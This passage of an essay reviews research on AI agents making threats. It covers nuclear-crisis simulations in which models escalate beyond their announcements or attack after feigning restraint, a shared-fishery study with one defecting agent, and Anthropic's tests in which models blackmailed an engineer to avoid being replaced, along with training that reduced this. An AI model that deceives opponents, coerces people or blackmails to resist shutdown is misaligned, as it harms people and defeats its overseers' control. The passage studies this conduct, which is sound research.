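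Escalation could still win games. In the nine games without a deadline, Claude won all six it played against other models, mostly by escalating further than they would. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear signalling gave way to nuclear use, it escalated further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline despite having slightly more nuclear power than its opponents. Its opponents treated its announcements of restraint as credible. This fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear weapons do little for a state that nobody expects to use them.

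Deadlines reversed the result. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a fixed end, while Claude won only two of six. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear attack on turn 19. A rule that sometimes made actions more extreme by accident turned the attack into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear level. An agent that seems harmless may invite threats, but its opponent can also become less careful.

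Two copies of Claude that each found the other highly credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Payne takes this as evidence that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it, though it is only one game. The game has the structure of Chicken when each driver hopes the other will swerve. One copy reasoned that if it backed down, every rival would learn that pressure worked. The owner of a chain store might justify a price war in the same way.

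The simulation supports the doubts about refusing to give in to threats more than the case for it. Never conceding doesn't necessarily discourage threats from agents that also never concede. But the scenarios encouraged this behaviour. The models played leaders with set personalities, some scenarios described terrible consequences for backing down, and every game ended with a winner. The stakes were also only simulated. Twenty-one games are too few to separate the effect of a deadline from the other differences between the scenarios.

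### Damage to a group

A threat between two agents can also hurt others who depend on them. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put four AI agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a fishery, and gave one of them a plan for behaving badly, which could involve threats, lies, greed, punishment, panic buying or rushing to act first. Four cooperating GPT-4.1 mini agents kept the resource going for all 12 rounds and collected 120 units each. With one uncooperative agent, the resource lasted about five rounds and the average fell to 48 units.

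Those last figures average over all six kinds of bad behaviour. Threats were in the middle of the range, doing less damage than greed and more than lies. The study doesn't show whether threats benefit the agent who makes them, because it measured the agents' average catch, not the threatener's own. A fisherman who scares the others off might do well even as the fishery collapses. With only 12 rounds, he also has less reason to care about the collapse than if he planned to fish there all his life.

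### Whether AI agents make threats unprompted

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from many developers sometimes used blackmail. A model working for a fictional company learned from emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models then threatened to reveal the affair unless he left them running. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

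Those models are now old. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company found that the behavior came mainly from the text models are first trained on, and that later training, mostly on ordinary conversations, had failed to remove it. Its researchers suspect that stories about misbehaving machines played a part. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

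A perfect score on a well-known blackmail test can overstate how well a model behaves in other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer post also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, report that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios much like those in the test. No other released model had this training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

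The researchers also compared training methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests that covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations lowered this to 15 per cent, and training on examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and carried over better to other tests.

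These are Anthropic's results for its own products, and the company says its methods can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. The results also cover only whether a model makes threats. The fictional engineer never had a chance to refuse, so the tests don't show whether blackmail would have worked.

*How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, a forthcoming paper by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, studies how AI agents reason about the two. Smith and colleagues note that it does not test how well agents can use them. The surrogate-goal experiments in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* also tested only the target's side of a threat.

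So far, the evidence from AI agents gives some practical support to the moral objection to threats, since the scheduling pair lost much more from coercion than the coercer gained. It also suggests that developers can do much to stop agents from making threats. It does not yet test the main argument for refusal, that threateners will leave alone targets they expect to refuse.

The claim that refusing to give in deters threats would be unusually easy to test with AI agents. Researchers could give some targets a fixed policy of refusing and others a fixed policy of giving in, and let the threatener read the target's policy in half of the runs. The threatener could trade honestly, threaten or walk away, and carrying out a punishment would lower its own payoff. If the claim is right, threats against targets that refuse should become rare when the threatener can read their policy, and stay common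 when it can't. A second version could let the threatener commit to punishing refusal before it reads the policy. If threats against these targets then became common again, the doubts about refusal would be right for threateners that can commit early.
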